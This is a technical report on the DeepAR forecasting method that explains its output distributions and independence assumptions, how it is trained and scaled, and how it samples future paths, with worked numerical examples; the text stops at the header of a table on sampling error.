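# DeepAR: probabilistic forecasting with recurrent networks, and the assumption of Gaussian outputs

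## What DeepAR is and what it assumes about the data

DeepAR is a method for forecasting time series with a neural network. One network learns from many related series together, such as the daily sales of every product in an online shop, and produces a probability distribution over future values for each series. Researchers at Amazon released the method in 2017, and researchers developing new forecasting models still use it as a baseline. DeepAR allows many output distributions. One common configuration treats each future value as a draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve, and many researchers therefore describe DeepAR as a model with Gaussian outputs. Even in that configuration, the Gaussian assumption is narrower than readers tend to suppose.

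### Why a forecast needs a distribution

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, usually at equal intervals, such as a household's hourly electricity use or a shop's daily umbrella sales. A point forecast gives one number for each future step, while a probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values and how likely each is. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions for which one number is not enough. Health authorities planning hospital capacity need to know how uncertain the case counts are, and financial risk managers care more about the extremes of the distribution than its centre.

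Retail stock is the case closest to DeepAR's origins. Suppose a shop earns 4 euros on every umbrella it sells and loses 1 euro on every umbrella left over. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that demand is at most $q$. Once the shop has ordered $q$ umbrellas, one more earns 4 euros with probability $1-F(q)$ and loses 1 euro with probability $F(q)$. The shop should keep adding umbrellas until the expected gain equals the expected loss, $4(1-F(q)) = F(q)$, which gives $F(q) = 0.8$. The order that maximizes expected profit is therefore the 0.8 quantile of demand, the value that demand stays at or below with probability 0.8.

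If demand follows a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the 0.8 quantile is about 117. A shop that ordered the mean would run short on half of all days. For a second product with the same mean but a standard deviation of 50, the shop would need to order 142, yet a forecast of the mean alone would be the same for both products. The quantile rises as the margin grows relative to the cost of leftovers. With a margin of 19 euros per unit and a cost of 1 euro per leftover, it is the 0.95 quantile, and the shop's profit then depends on how accurately the forecast describes the upper tail.

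### The terms

For a quantity that varies continuously, the probability of any single exact value is zero, so statisticians work with a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability that the value falls in that interval. The likelihood of an observation is the density that a model assigned to the observed value, or the probability for counts. Under the bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, a day with 120 sales has a density of about 0.012 and a day with 160 sales about 0.0002. The likelihood of a model that forecast this curve would be about 55 times lower on the second day. DeepAR learns by adjusting the network to make the likelihood of the training data as high as it can.

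In this report, the output distribution is the probability distribution of the next value, whose parameters the network predicts. A Gaussian output distribution has two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation, and the network predicts new values for both at every step. Forecasters also use "likelihood" loosely for the family of distributions, as in "a Gaussian likelihood", and some papers use "emission distribution" or "noise model" for the same thing.

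A covariate is an extra input that helps to explain the series, such as the price, a promotion or the day of the week. *How the DeepAR Algorithm Works*, by Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that the version AWS sells through its SageMaker platform accepts a time-varying covariate only if the user can supply its future values. A user can therefore include a weather forecast but not tomorrow's actual weather. Supplying future values also lets the user forecast sales at a different price.

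A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The state is its only memory of earlier steps. Plain recurrent networks tend to lose old information quickly. Most versions of DeepAR use LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, which add a separate memory with learned gates that control how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much affects the output. DeepAR's networks are small by current standards, and SageMaker's default is two layers of 40 cells.

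### One model for many series

Classical forecasting methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing are mostly local, meaning the forecaster estimates separate parameters for each series from that series alone. A global model learns one shared set of parameters from all the series. *GluonTS* (Alexandrov, Benidis and colleagues, 2019), a paper on Amazon's open-source forecasting library of the same name, notes that forecasters had used neural networks for decades, but usually as local models and with mixed results. A single series provides few observations for estimating a network's many parameters.

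DeepAR is a global model. David Salinas, Valentin Flunkert and Jan Gasthaus of Amazon released it as a preprint in 2017, and the journal version, Salinas, Flunkert and colleagues' *DeepAR* (2020), appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* with Tim Januschowski as fourth author. They needed to forecast demand for hundreds of thousands of retail products, many of them new or slow to sell, and had no time to choose and tune a model for each by hand. Three weeks of sales of a new toy don't show how Christmas affects demand, but the histories of other toys do, so DeepAR trains one recurrent network on all the histories. At each step the network takes in the previous value of the series and the covariates, updates its state, and passes the state to its last layer, the output head, which turns it into the parameters of the output distribution. The model is autoregressive, hence the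 "AR", because each value serves as input for predicting the next. To forecast several steps ahead, the program draws a value from the distribution, feeds it back as if it had been observed, and draws again.

AWS's *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm* states that DeepAR starts to outperform ARIMA and exponential smoothing when a dataset contains hundreds of related series, and that the older methods may well be more accurate on a single series. The page gives a minimum of 300 observations in total across all series. It also uses "global" more narrowly than the research papers do, to mean a model trained without covariates or group labels.

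### Which distribution DeepAR assumes

Salinas and colleagues state that their approach does not assume Gaussian noise. They use a Gaussian for real-valued data and a negative binomial for counts. The negative binomial covers only whole numbers from zero upwards and allows the variance to exceed the mean, as sales data usually require. They also mention other options, such as the beta distribution for values between 0 and 1 and mixtures of several distributions. A program must be able to draw samples from the chosen distribution quickly and compute the log-likelihood and its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the network.

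The main software packages follow this open design but have different defaults. AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters* lists Gaussian, beta, negative binomial and Student's t outputs, plus a setting that learns only a point forecast. The default is Student's t, a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian, which means it gives more probability to values far from the centre. AWS recommends it for "bursty" data. Student's t is also the default for the DeepAR model in AutoGluon, an open-source machine-learning library that builds on GluonTS, and for Nixtla's *DeepAR*, part of the NeuralForecast library. PyTorch Forecasting's *DeepAR* and the PaddleTS version default to the Gaussian. Two people who both "ran DeepAR with default settings" may therefore have tested different distributions. GluonTS offers an even wider choice of outputs. Alexandrov and colleagues describe a DeepAR in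 GluonTS that can output a flexible quantile function instead of a named distribution.

The Gaussian label persists because many later authors describe and run the Gaussian version. *Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks* (2026), on sharing radio capacity among mobile users, describes DeepAR "in its standard formulation" as outputting the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. It then removes the Gaussian head and trains the network to output a quantile directly, which is good evidence that the head is not essential. Darts' *Probabilistic RNN*, a tutorial for another forecasting library, presents a network "almost identical to DeepAR" and uses a Gaussian output throughout.

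Not everyone uses DeepAR with Gaussian outputs. *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025) studies intermittent demand, where most periods have no sales, and runs DeepAR with a negative binomial. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (2025) describes Gaussian or Student's t as the usual choice for continuous data.

Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026), in *EngressionTS*, correctly describe DeepAR as Gaussian for continuous data and negative binomial for counts. They then use Gaussian outputs, attached to a range of neural networks, to represent all methods that predict a distribution's parameters. On solar power, electricity use and road traffic, they find that these outputs often give intervals that are too wide, and they blame strict distributional assumptions that real data violate. That is a fair finding about the Gaussian, but it may not hold for the whole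 class. Solar output cannot fall below zero and road occupancy lies between 0 and 1, so a forecaster following the DeepAR paper's advice would at least have tried a beta output on the traffic data. The experiment does not show how well that would have worked.

### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse

Even in the Gaussian version, "the Gaussian assumption" often stands in for two further assumptions that have nothing to do with bell curves. Write $z_{i,t}$ for the value of series $i$ at time $t$, and $\mu_{i,t}$ and $\sigma_{i,t}$ for the mean and standard deviation that the network predicted for it one step earlier. The standardised error is

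$$\varepsilon_{i,t} = \frac{z_{i,t}-\mu_{i,t}}{\sigma_{i,t}},$$

the miss measured in units of the uncertainty the network had announced.

The Gaussian assumption is about the shape of the next value's distribution. Given the past, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Using a different output head changes this assumption but not the others.

DeepAR also assumes that errors are independent over time, given the network's state. If the forecast was too low today, that should not help predict whether it will be too low tomorrow, because the state should already include any information in today's error. This depends on how well the network's state summarizes the past, and it can fail with any output distribution. The values themselves can still depend on each other, because the network takes each value as an input to the next step. A simulated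 future that starts high can therefore stay high.

DeepAR also assumes independence across series. The series share the network's parameters, but the model simulates each product's future without using what it drew for the others. A heatwave that the covariates don't capture will raise sales of every cold drink at once, and the model can't represent this shared error. The effect on totals can be very large. Suppose there are 100 products, each with a forecast standard deviation of 10 units. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of total sales is 100. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, it is about 554, and a warehouse planned on the smaller figure will overflow or run empty far more often than expected. Again, switching each series from a Gaussian to a Student's t doesn't fix the problem. PyTorch Forecasting offers a multivariate normal loss that models the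 series jointly, but the result is a different network, called DeepVAR.

Which assumption matters most depends on the decision. A shop that restocks each product every night relies mostly on the shape of the next day's distribution. A shop that orders weekly also needs the errors to combine correctly over seven days, and the planner of a shared warehouse needs them to combine correctly across products.

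### Gaussian given the past

The assumption about shape applies to the distribution of the next value, conditional on all the input the network has received up to that point. It doesn't specify the shape of a histogram of all the values pooled together.

The Darts tutorial uses an artificial series made of a sine wave plus Gaussian noise whose strength rises and falls over time. Each value is exactly Gaussian around the wave, but a histogram of the whole series has two humps because a sine wave spends most of its time near its top and bottom. The network receives the noise strength as a covariate and widens its forecasts when the noise is strong. Daily sales at a shop that sells about 100 units on weekdays and 200 on Saturdays would also have a two-humped histogram, and a Gaussian forecast would still be fine for either kind of day.

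Heavy tails can arise in the same way. Suppose a series has mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 on a random half of days and 3 on the other half, and the network can predict which kind of day is coming. Each day's value follows a Gaussian, but in the pooled data, values more than four overall standard deviations from the mean occur about once in 700 days, compared with roughly once in 16,000 for a single Gaussian. An analyst who looked only at the pooled histogram would wrongly reject the Gaussian assumption.

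Financial returns behave somewhat like this, with calm and turbulent stretches. GARCH, the standard model of this pattern, makes each day's variance depend on the size of recent moves. *FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated financial series, tested DeepAR with a Gaussian output whose standard deviation changes over time. DeepAR had the best CRPS (continuous ranked probability score, which grades a whole forecast distribution; lower is better) in 24 of 30 settings. The paper attributes this to the close match between DeepAR's structure and the GARCH processes behind some of the simulations. The result shows that a conditional Gaussian can handle data of this type when the data are simulated to fit the assumption, but it is weaker evidence about real markets. DeepAR lost its lead in some of the settings where, even given the past, the next value's distribution had several peaks or the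 value was often exactly zero.

A histogram of the data can rule out a conditional Gaussian if it shows repeated exact values, such as zeros, because a Gaussian with a positive standard deviation gives any single value a probability of zero. If a third of the days in a sales record show exactly no sales, no sequence of means and standard deviations could have generated it. The histogram's shape alone cannot rule out a conditional Gaussian, so other departures have to be checked in the standardised errors, which are calculated by subtracting the network's predicted mean from each observation and dividing by its predicted standard deviation.

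## Preparing the data and training the network

To train DeepAR, a program feeds the network many short stretches of past data and adjusts its weights until the network assigns a high likelihood to the values that followed. Much of the method concerns how the program cuts, labels and rescales those stretches beforehand.

### Cutting the series into windows

Each training example is a window of fixed length. The network first reads the conditioning range, which software packages call the context, and then the prediction range, which is as long as the forecasts the user wants. AWS gives the example of an hourly series with a context of 12 hours and a prediction range of 6. A series of 1,000 hours contains 983 such windows, so even a modest dataset provides many examples. During training, both ranges lie in the past, so all their values are available.

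Salinas and colleagues require real data for the whole prediction range, but they let a window begin before the series does and fill the gap with zeros. For a toy that went on sale ten days ago, a window with 28 days of context and 7 days to predict could have 25 zeros and 3 real days of context, followed by the 7 days to predict. The network learns from windows like this how new products behave when there is almost no history. SageMaker ignores any series shorter than the prediction range, since no window could fit.

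The network has to get calendar information from the covariates, because windows start at arbitrary dates and a value's position in the window doesn't indicate its date. The fifth step may be a Monday in March in one window and a Friday in December in the next.

### Covariates and lagged values

Salinas and colleagues use an "age" covariate, the time since the first observation of the series, in all their experiments. It lets the network learn the typical rise and decline of a product. They also add calendar covariates that match the frequency of the data: hour of the day and day of the week for hourly series, week of the year for weekly series, and month of the year for monthly series. They rescale every covariate to mean 0 and variance 1. SageMaker automatically derives a longer list, which for daily data includes the day of the week, day of the month and day of the year.

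The network also receives a label for each series through an embedding, a short list of numbers learned for each label. Products that behave alike tend to get similar lists. For Amazon's retail data the label was a coarse product category such as clothing, and for the smaller public datasets it was the identity of the individual series. An identity label lets the network learn the patterns of a particular customer or road, but unlike a category label, it does not help with a series that did not exist at training time. AWS notes that a model trained on red shoes and blue dresses can forecast blue shoes if type and colour are separate labels, though it cannot handle a colour that was not in its training data.

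Later software added lagged inputs. The original network receives only the previous value, so to use sales from the same date last year, it would need a context of more than 365 days and would have to preserve that figure through hundreds of state updates. The GluonTS version, as Alexandrov and colleagues describe it, also receives earlier values at fixed lags. For hourly data, these may be one hour, one day, two days and one week. For daily data, SageMaker uses lags of one, two, three and four weeks and one year, according to AWS. The context can then be much shorter than a year, but the user must still supply the entire series when requesting a forecast, because the program looks up the lagged values outside the context.

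### The network and its loss

Write $x_{i,t}$ for the covariates that go with the value $z_{i,t}$, and $h_{i,t}$ for the network's state. At each step the network computes

$$h_{i,t} = h(h_{i,t-1},\, z_{i,t-1},\, x_{i,t}),$$

where the function $h$ is a stack of LSTM layers with the same weights at every step and for every series. The state and the previous value both start at zero. Salinas and colleagues also use the same weights in the conditioning range and the prediction range, so the network does not switch to a separate forecasting part when the context ends.

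The output head turns the state into the parameters $\theta(h_{i,t})$ of the output distribution. For a Gaussian these are

$$\mu = w_\mu^\top h_{i,t} + b_\mu, \qquad \sigma = \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,w_\sigma^\top h_{i,t} + b_\sigma}\right).$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant, and it can take any value. The standard deviation has to be positive, so the head computes another weighted sum and passes it through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$. Softplus is close to $x$ when $x$ is large, and close to zero but still positive when $x$ is very negative.

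If $t_0$ is the first step of the prediction range and $T$ the last, the likelihood of the whole range is a product of one-step likelihoods:

$$p(z_{i,t_0:T} \mid z_{i,1:t_0-1}, x_{i,1:T}) = \prod_{t=t_0}^{T} \ell\big(z_{i,t} \mid \theta(h_{i,t})\big).$$

Any joint distribution equals a product of each value's distribution given the earlier ones, so the factorisation requires no assumptions. The model's assumptions are that $\ell$ has the right form for each of these distributions and that $h_{i,t}$ retains everything relevant from the past.

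Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum of one penalty per step across all windows. Because the network also produces a distribution at each step of the conditioning range, Salinas and colleagues include those steps in the loss.

This calculation is much harder in other probabilistic models of time series, such as state-space models, where the hidden state changes partly at random. To find the likelihood of the data in such a model, the forecaster has to average over all the paths the state might have taken, which has a closed-form solution only in special cases. DeepAR's state is also unobserved, but the weights and inputs determine it completely. One pass through the window therefore gives the state at every step, and the program can compute the loss and its gradient directly. During this pass the network always receives the true previous value,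 whereas in forecasting it has to use values sampled from its own predictions.

### Scaling

Salinas and colleagues found an approximate power law in a histogram of sales across roughly 500,000 products. The number of products at a given sales level falls roughly as a power of that level. Most products sell a handful of units, a few sell thousands of times as many, and no sales level is typical.

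An LSTM handles such a range poorly. Its gates apply functions that flatten out within a few units of zero. The function $\tanh$, for example, is 0.9999 at 5 and even closer to 1 at 500 or 5,000. A network that received raw sales would have to learn tiny input weights to tell large values apart, and the sales of slow-selling products would then barely affect it. The same output head would also have to produce a mean of 2 for one product and 20,000 for another.

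DeepAR therefore gives each window a scale factor, one plus the average over its conditioning range:

$$\nu_i = 1 + \bar z_i,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is that average.

DeepAR divides the values entering the network by $\nu_i$ and multiplies the scale-dependent parameters that the network outputs by $\nu_i$. For a Gaussian, these are the mean and the standard deviation. With real-valued data, a forecaster could get the same effect by dividing the series beforehand. This does not work for counts, because dividing them can produce fractions, whereas rescaling the parameters works for both kinds of data.

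Salinas and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, and it has weaknesses. The added 1 prevents division by zero for products without sales, but it also leaves small series small. A product that averages 0.5 units a day gets $\nu = 1.5$ and average inputs of 0.33, while a product that averages 99 gets inputs close to 1. For daily stock returns with a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, $\nu$ is practically 1 and the scaling does nothing. If a series averages exactly $-1$, the formula gives zero. AutoGluon instead scales by the mean absolute value of each context window, according to its list of models, *Forecasting Time Series*, which would bring the stock returns to a normal size. Neither rule subtracts the level. Temperatures of about 290 kelvin that vary by 5 degrees become numbers near 1 that vary by less than 0.02, so it is better to subtract the average first.

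### One training step in numbers

Suppose a product sold an average of 99 units a day over the conditioning range, so $\nu = 100$. Yesterday's sales of 120 enter the network as 1.2. After the update of the state, the two weighted sums in the output head come to 1.1 and $-1.5$. The predicted mean is $100 \times 1.1 = 110$. Softplus turns $-1.5$ into 0.2014, which makes the standard deviation about 20.1. The shop then sells 130 units. The negative log-likelihood is

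$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \log\sigma + \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} \approx 0.92 + 3.00 + 0.49 = 4.41.$$

The middle term penalises wide forecasts, and the last term penalises errors relative to the predicted standard deviation, so the network gains nothing by always predicting a very large or very small one.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the first output is about $-4.9$, so the weight update will raise the mean. For the second output it is only 0.01, because the miss of 20 units nearly equals the standard deviation of 20.1. If the shop had sold 170 units, the loss would have been about 8.4 and the two gradients $-14.8$ and $-7.1$, so the update would have raised the mean and widened the forecast.

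In scaled units, the same loss for an observation of 1.3 under a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2014 is about $-0.19$. This differs from 4.41 by $\log 100$, or 4.61, which does not depend on the weights, so both versions have the same gradient. A product selling 100 units a day and one selling 10,000 therefore contribute equally to the gradient if their scaled histories look alike.

Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, proved that when a program converts point forecasts back to original units before computing the loss, each series' gradient grows with its scale factor for absolute error and quantile loss, and with the square of that factor for squared error. In one of their examples, a series on a scale of 52 has about 2,700 times the gradient of a series on a scale of 1. They also note that a negative log-likelihood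 avoids this problem because the conversion changes it only by a constant. This holds for Gaussian and Student's t outputs, but not exactly for a negative binomial, whose distribution changes shape with the size of the counts.

### Drawing large series more often

Even if every window has equal influence on training, fast sellers are underrepresented because there are so few of them. If 990 products average 1 unit a day and 10 average 1,000, picking products uniformly at random takes only 1% of the windows from the fast sellers. Salinas and colleagues were concerned that the network would underfit these products, which may behave differently from slow sellers and often matter more to the business. They therefore draw each window with probability proportional to $\nu_i$. In the example, $\nu$ is 2 for the slow sellers and 1,001 for the fast sellers, so the fast sellers now supply 83% of the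 windows.

To see what scaling and weighted sampling contribute, Salinas and colleagues compared DeepAR with a version that used neither but had the same kind of network and a negative binomial output. The two versions did about equally well on monthly demand for car parts, where volumes do not follow a power law. The full method was more accurate on Amazon's sales data. This supports the view that the skew in volumes causes the problem, but the comparison can't show how much each technique contributes because it removes both at once.

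Stepka and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with DeepAR's sampling. Choosing windows in proportion to $\nu_i$ gives each series, on average, the same relative weight as absolute error in original units would. Stepka and colleagues removed that weight, which reduced the mean absolute scaled error (each series' errors divided by those of a simple benchmark) in all 24 of their comparisons on pretrained forecasting models and in 16 of 20 on models trained for a single dataset. They did not test DeepAR's sampling scheme, and their measure counts a slow seller's relative error as heavily as a bestseller's. A retailer that cares about total units has good reason to favour large series, but when one dataset mixes watts with kilowatts, or currencies with temperatures, the scale depends on the choice of unit and should not influence the sampling. AWS describes SageMaker's version as drawing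 several random windows from each series and mentions no weights.

### Missing values

A shop that runs out of umbrellas records zero sales, although customers may have wanted twenty. If the forecaster treats those zeros as demand, the forecasts are too low. Salinas and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the low forecast leads to smaller orders, more empty shelves and still lower forecasts.

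The remedy in DeepAR is to mark the value as missing. The network still predicts a distribution at that step, and the program draws a value from it as the next input. The step adds nothing to the loss, since there is no observation to compare with the forecast. Each pass over the window draws a new value, so the network trains on a range of plausible demands instead of one guess.

The sampled value depends only on data from before the gap. If sales were 20 before the missing day and 60 on the day after, demand had probably begun to climb on the missing day, but the sampled value does not reflect that. This matters little for short gaps. Salinas and colleagues left their experiments with missing data out of the paper, so it gives no evidence of the procedure's accuracy.

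SageMaker accepts missing values in the series itself, coded as null or NaN ("not a number"), but not in the covariates. A user whose database stores stockouts as zeros has to convert those zeros first, because the program cannot recognise them as missing values.

### Settings

Salinas and colleagues trained the network with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and stopped when it no longer improved. They used three LSTM layers in every experiment and chose the number of cells by search. Training on the 500,000 Amazon series and forecasting them took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. Current packages use somewhat smaller networks by default.

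| Setting | Salinas and colleagues, hourly electricity | Salinas and colleagues, weekly Amazon sales | AWS, SageMaker default | AutoGluon default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cells per layer | 40 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Windows per batch | 64 | 512 | 128 | 64 |
| Context | 168 hours | 52 weeks | set by the user | twice the horizon, at least 10 steps |
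| Horizon | 24 hours | 52 weeks | set by the user | set by the user |

With 20 inputs per step, a network with two layers of 40 cells has about 23,000 weights, and one with three layers of 120 has about 300,000. PyTorch Forecasting defaults to two layers of only 10 cells, or about 2,000 weights. Benchmarks that run DeepAR with default settings can therefore use networks that differ tenfold in size, as well as different output distributions.

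AWS's *Tune a DeepAR Model* ranks the number of epochs as the setting with the greatest effect on accuracy, followed by context length, batch size, learning rate and number of cells. The ranking does not include the number of layers. In SageMaker, an epoch is one pass over the training data, and AWS gives 10 to 1,000 epochs as typical. AutoGluon defines an epoch as 50 batches, so its limit of 100 epochs comes to 320,000 windows regardless of the dataset's size. A user who copies the number of epochs from one package to the other can therefore train for far too long or far too briefly.

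AWS suggests starting with a context as long as the forecast horizon, since the lags already reach further back. It advises against horizons above 400 steps, which make the model slow and less accurate, and recommends using coarser data instead, such as 5-minute averages of 1-minute values. SageMaker applies zoneout at a default rate of 0.1, which leaves a random tenth of the cells without an update at each iteration so that the network does not rely too much on any one cell.

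The amount of data probably matters more than any of these settings. AWS says DeepAR starts to beat the older methods with hundreds of related series, and a benchmark by Alexandrov and colleagues shows how much it matters that the series are related. They trained DeepAR on 11 datasets with the same settings. On the monthly data from the M4 forecasting competition, 48,000 series from unconnected fields such as finance, industry and demography, automatically tuned ARIMA did better, with a CRPS of 0.097 against DeepAR's 0.135. ARIMA also won on the daily, weekly and quarterly M4 data. DeepAR won on the hourly M4 data, with 0.034 against 0.040, and on stock returns. Tuning might have narrowed some of the gaps, but even tens of thousands of series do not guarantee DeepAR an advantage when they have little in common.

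### Faults in training and how to recognise them

New users often mistake a negative loss for a fault. In *Loss takes a negative value*, a thread on the forum of the framework that GluonTS first ran on, a DeepAR user reports a final loss of about $-3.83$ and asks whether this can be correct. It can, because a density may exceed 1, and its negative logarithm is then below zero, as in the scaled version of the worked example. For a single series, a Gaussian forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.005 and errors of matching size would have an average loss of $-3.83$. The loss depends on the units of the data, so it is hard to interpret by itself. It is more useful to compare it with the loss of a fixed Gaussian that has the mean and standard deviation $s$ of the data, which is $\log s + 1.42$. A network that does no better than this on the same data has learned nothing useful about the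 series.

A loss that keeps falling and then jumps, or turns into NaN, is usually a sign that the predicted standard deviation is collapsing. Suppose a product sells nothing for months. The network can predict a mean of exactly zero, and each tenfold cut in the standard deviation then lowers the loss by another 2.3, with no limit. At a scaled standard deviation of 0.001, a single sale that misses the mean by 0.5 adds about 125,000 to the loss and has a gradient of 500,000 with respect to the mean. One such step can ruin the weights. A lower learning rate slows the collapse, and a floor under the standard deviation prevents it. GluonTS also clips gradients, and *deep_ar*, the manual page for running GluonTS's DeepAR from R, gives 10 as the default limit. Clipping protects the weights from a single bad step, but a Gaussian is still the wrong distribution for a series full of exact zeros.

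The opposite fault, an overly wide forecast, is harder to spot. The gradient for the mean is the error divided by the variance, so with a scaled error of 0.2, it drops from 5 to 0.05 when the standard deviation grows from 0.2 to 2. When a pattern is hard to fit early in training, the network can reduce its loss by widening the forecast there, which then slows learning of the pattern. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes this slowdown for both the mean and the variance. A plot shows a flat mean with a wide band across weekly peaks that a person could easily predict, but the loss levels off and nothing else seems wrong.

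*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the log-likelihood loss. It proposes multiplying each point's loss by the predicted variance raised to a power $\beta$, and treating that weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary loss, while $\beta = 1$ cancels the variance in the gradient for the mean, so the mean is trained as it would be under squared error. The paper reports considerable improvements in the error of the mean and the log-likelihood across several tasks. A DeepAR user who tries this should compute the weight in scaled units, because in original units the variance contains $\nu^2$ and the weight would bring back the dependence on scale that the log-likelihood avoids.

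*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* is more reserved about such remedies because most of them add settings to tune and often make the mean less accurate. It credits one method from 2023 with avoiding both drawbacks by preventing the variance from influencing the shared layers, but the features those layers learn may then predict the variance poorly. All this work concerns regression networks in general. It establishes a mechanism that applies to any Gaussian head, but not how often that mechanism harms a DeepAR model.

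Networks can also predict too little variance for inputs unlike any in the training data, such as a price the shop has never charged. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) found that the predicted variance of an ordinary Gaussian network collapsed away from the data, but stayed roughly constant when the network predicted $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$ instead of the mean and variance. The training loss cannot reveal this fault, because the training data contain no such inputs. Users who rely on what-if forecasts can check for it by moving a covariate beyond its historical range and seeing whether the forecast band narrows.

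If the network memorises its training windows, the loss on them keeps falling while the loss on held-out data rises. AutoGluon stops training after 20 epochs without improvement on the held-out data. This data should come from a later period than the training data. Salinas and colleagues tuned their settings on a random tenth of the windows, but acknowledge that windows from separate periods would have been better, since neighbouring windows share most of their values. AWS advises leaving the last forecast horizon of every series out of training, then testing on the full series. It recommends choosing settings by accuracy on that test rather than by training loss.

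Some mistakes in the data produce no error message. SageMaker computes the calendar covariates from the start date the user gives for each series. If sales peak on Saturday and every start date is one day late, the network learns a Sunday peak instead, which does little harm. If only one supplier's series have the wrong dates, the Saturday peak is labeled Saturday in some series and Sunday in others. The network will then tend to predict a moderate rise on both days with wide prediction intervals, which looks like noisy demand.

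## Producing forecasts by sampling future paths

A trained DeepAR network gives only the distribution of the next value. A shop that orders stock for the next nine weeks needs the distribution of sales in week nine, or of all nine weeks together, and there is usually no formula for either. DeepAR therefore simulates many possible futures of the series, called sample paths, and estimates these distributions from them.

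### The sampling algorithm

Let $t_0$ be the first future step and $T$ the last.

1. The program computes the scale factor from the recent history, runs the network over that history with the observed values as inputs, and stores the resulting state.
2. It feeds in the last observed value and the covariates for step $t_0$. The network updates its state, and the output head gives the parameters of the distribution at $t_0$.
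3. The program draws a random value from that distribution.
4. It feeds the drawn value back in as if the shop had observed it, adds the covariates for the next step, and draws again. It continues until it reaches $T$. The drawn values form one sample path.
5. It returns to the stored state and repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random numbers, usually 100 or 200 times in all.

Statisticians call this ancestral sampling, because the program draws each value given the values that came before it. In the training example above, the network predicted a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 20.1 for a product with a scale factor of 100. If the first draw is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, the path's first value is about 126, which is divided by the scale factor to give the network an input of 1.26 at the next step. Another path might start at 95. The network's state then differs between the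 two paths, and so do the means and standard deviations it predicts.

In versions with lagged inputs, sampled values also replace observed ones in those inputs once the forecast extends past the lag. With daily data and a one-week lag, the lagged input on day eight of the forecast is the value sampled for day one.

Salinas and colleagues drew 200 paths per series, while Nixtla's default is 100. SageMaker users choose the number with each request, according to AWS's *DeepAR Inference Formats*. Paths can run in parallel, but the steps within a path must run in order because each uses the previous draw. Forecasting 500,000 products for 52 weeks with 200 paths each takes 5.2 billion network updates.

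The trained network can incorporate a new observation without retraining. *On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming* (Wang, Cevik and Bodur, 2020) relies on this in a production-planning study where the planner revises the forecast every period. The program feeds the latest sales figure into the network, which updates its state, and then draws new paths from that state.

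### Quantiles for one week and for nine

To estimate the 0.9 quantile of sales in week nine from 100 paths, the program takes the ninth value of every path, sorts the 100 values and picks the 90th. For the total over nine weeks, it adds up the nine values within each path, sorts the 100 totals and picks the 90th.

Adding up the nine weekly quantiles gives a different answer. Suppose the forecast for every week is Gaussian with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Each weekly 0.9 quantile is then about 126, and the nine add up to 1,131. This would be the 0.9 quantile of the total only if sales in all nine weeks were perfectly correlated. If the weeks are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 60 and its 0.9 quantile is 977. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, weeks two apart 0.25, and so on, it is 1,023 (taking the total as Gaussian too). The weekly forecasts are the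 same in all three cases, but the correlations between weeks differ, and only whole paths contain that information.

Salinas and colleagues tested whether DeepAR's paths capture this dependence in Amazon's sales data. At each future step they shuffled the drawn values among the paths, so that week two of one path might follow week one of another. Calibration for single weeks stayed the same because shuffling leaves the set of values at each step unchanged. For nine-week totals, calibration got worse and the 0.9 quantile loss rose by 10%. This loss weights each unit by which sales exceed the predicted quantile nine times as heavily as each unit by which they fall short of it. The original paths therefore contained information about how errors persist from week to week. The test doesn't establish that they contained all of it, and errors that remain correlated given the network's state require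 a different method.

AWS's service can return the mean, chosen quantiles or the raw samples. A user who wants the distribution of a total needs the raw samples, because the quantiles alone don't determine it.

Some decisions require whole sampled paths because costs depend on the order in which high and low demand arrive. In the planning problem that Wang and colleagues studied, a factory decides each period how much to make, and unsold stock and unmet orders carry over to the next. They used DeepAR's paths as demand scenarios for the optimisation. Measured by how far their cost exceeded the cost under perfect foresight, the resulting plans were 20% better on average than plans based on a first-order autoregressive model, in which each value is a linear function of the one before plus noise. However, the conditions favoured DeepAR, because Wang and colleagues picked series on which the forecasting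 methods differed noticeably and, for the Walmart sales data, gave DeepAR the actual future temperatures and fuel prices.

### How many paths are enough

Two runs of the same model on the same data give slightly different quantiles, because the random draws differ. For the $p$ quantile $q_p$ of a distribution with density $f$, estimated from $n$ independent paths, the standard error is approximately

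$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{f(q_p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A Gaussian's density falls quickly in the tails, so estimates of extreme quantiles are much noisier than estimates of the median. At the 0.9 quantile of a standard normal, the density is about 0.175, so 100 paths give a standard error of $0.03/0.175 \approx 0.17$. The table shows the standard error in units of the forecast's standard deviation.

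| Quantile | 100 paths | 200 paths | 1,000 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
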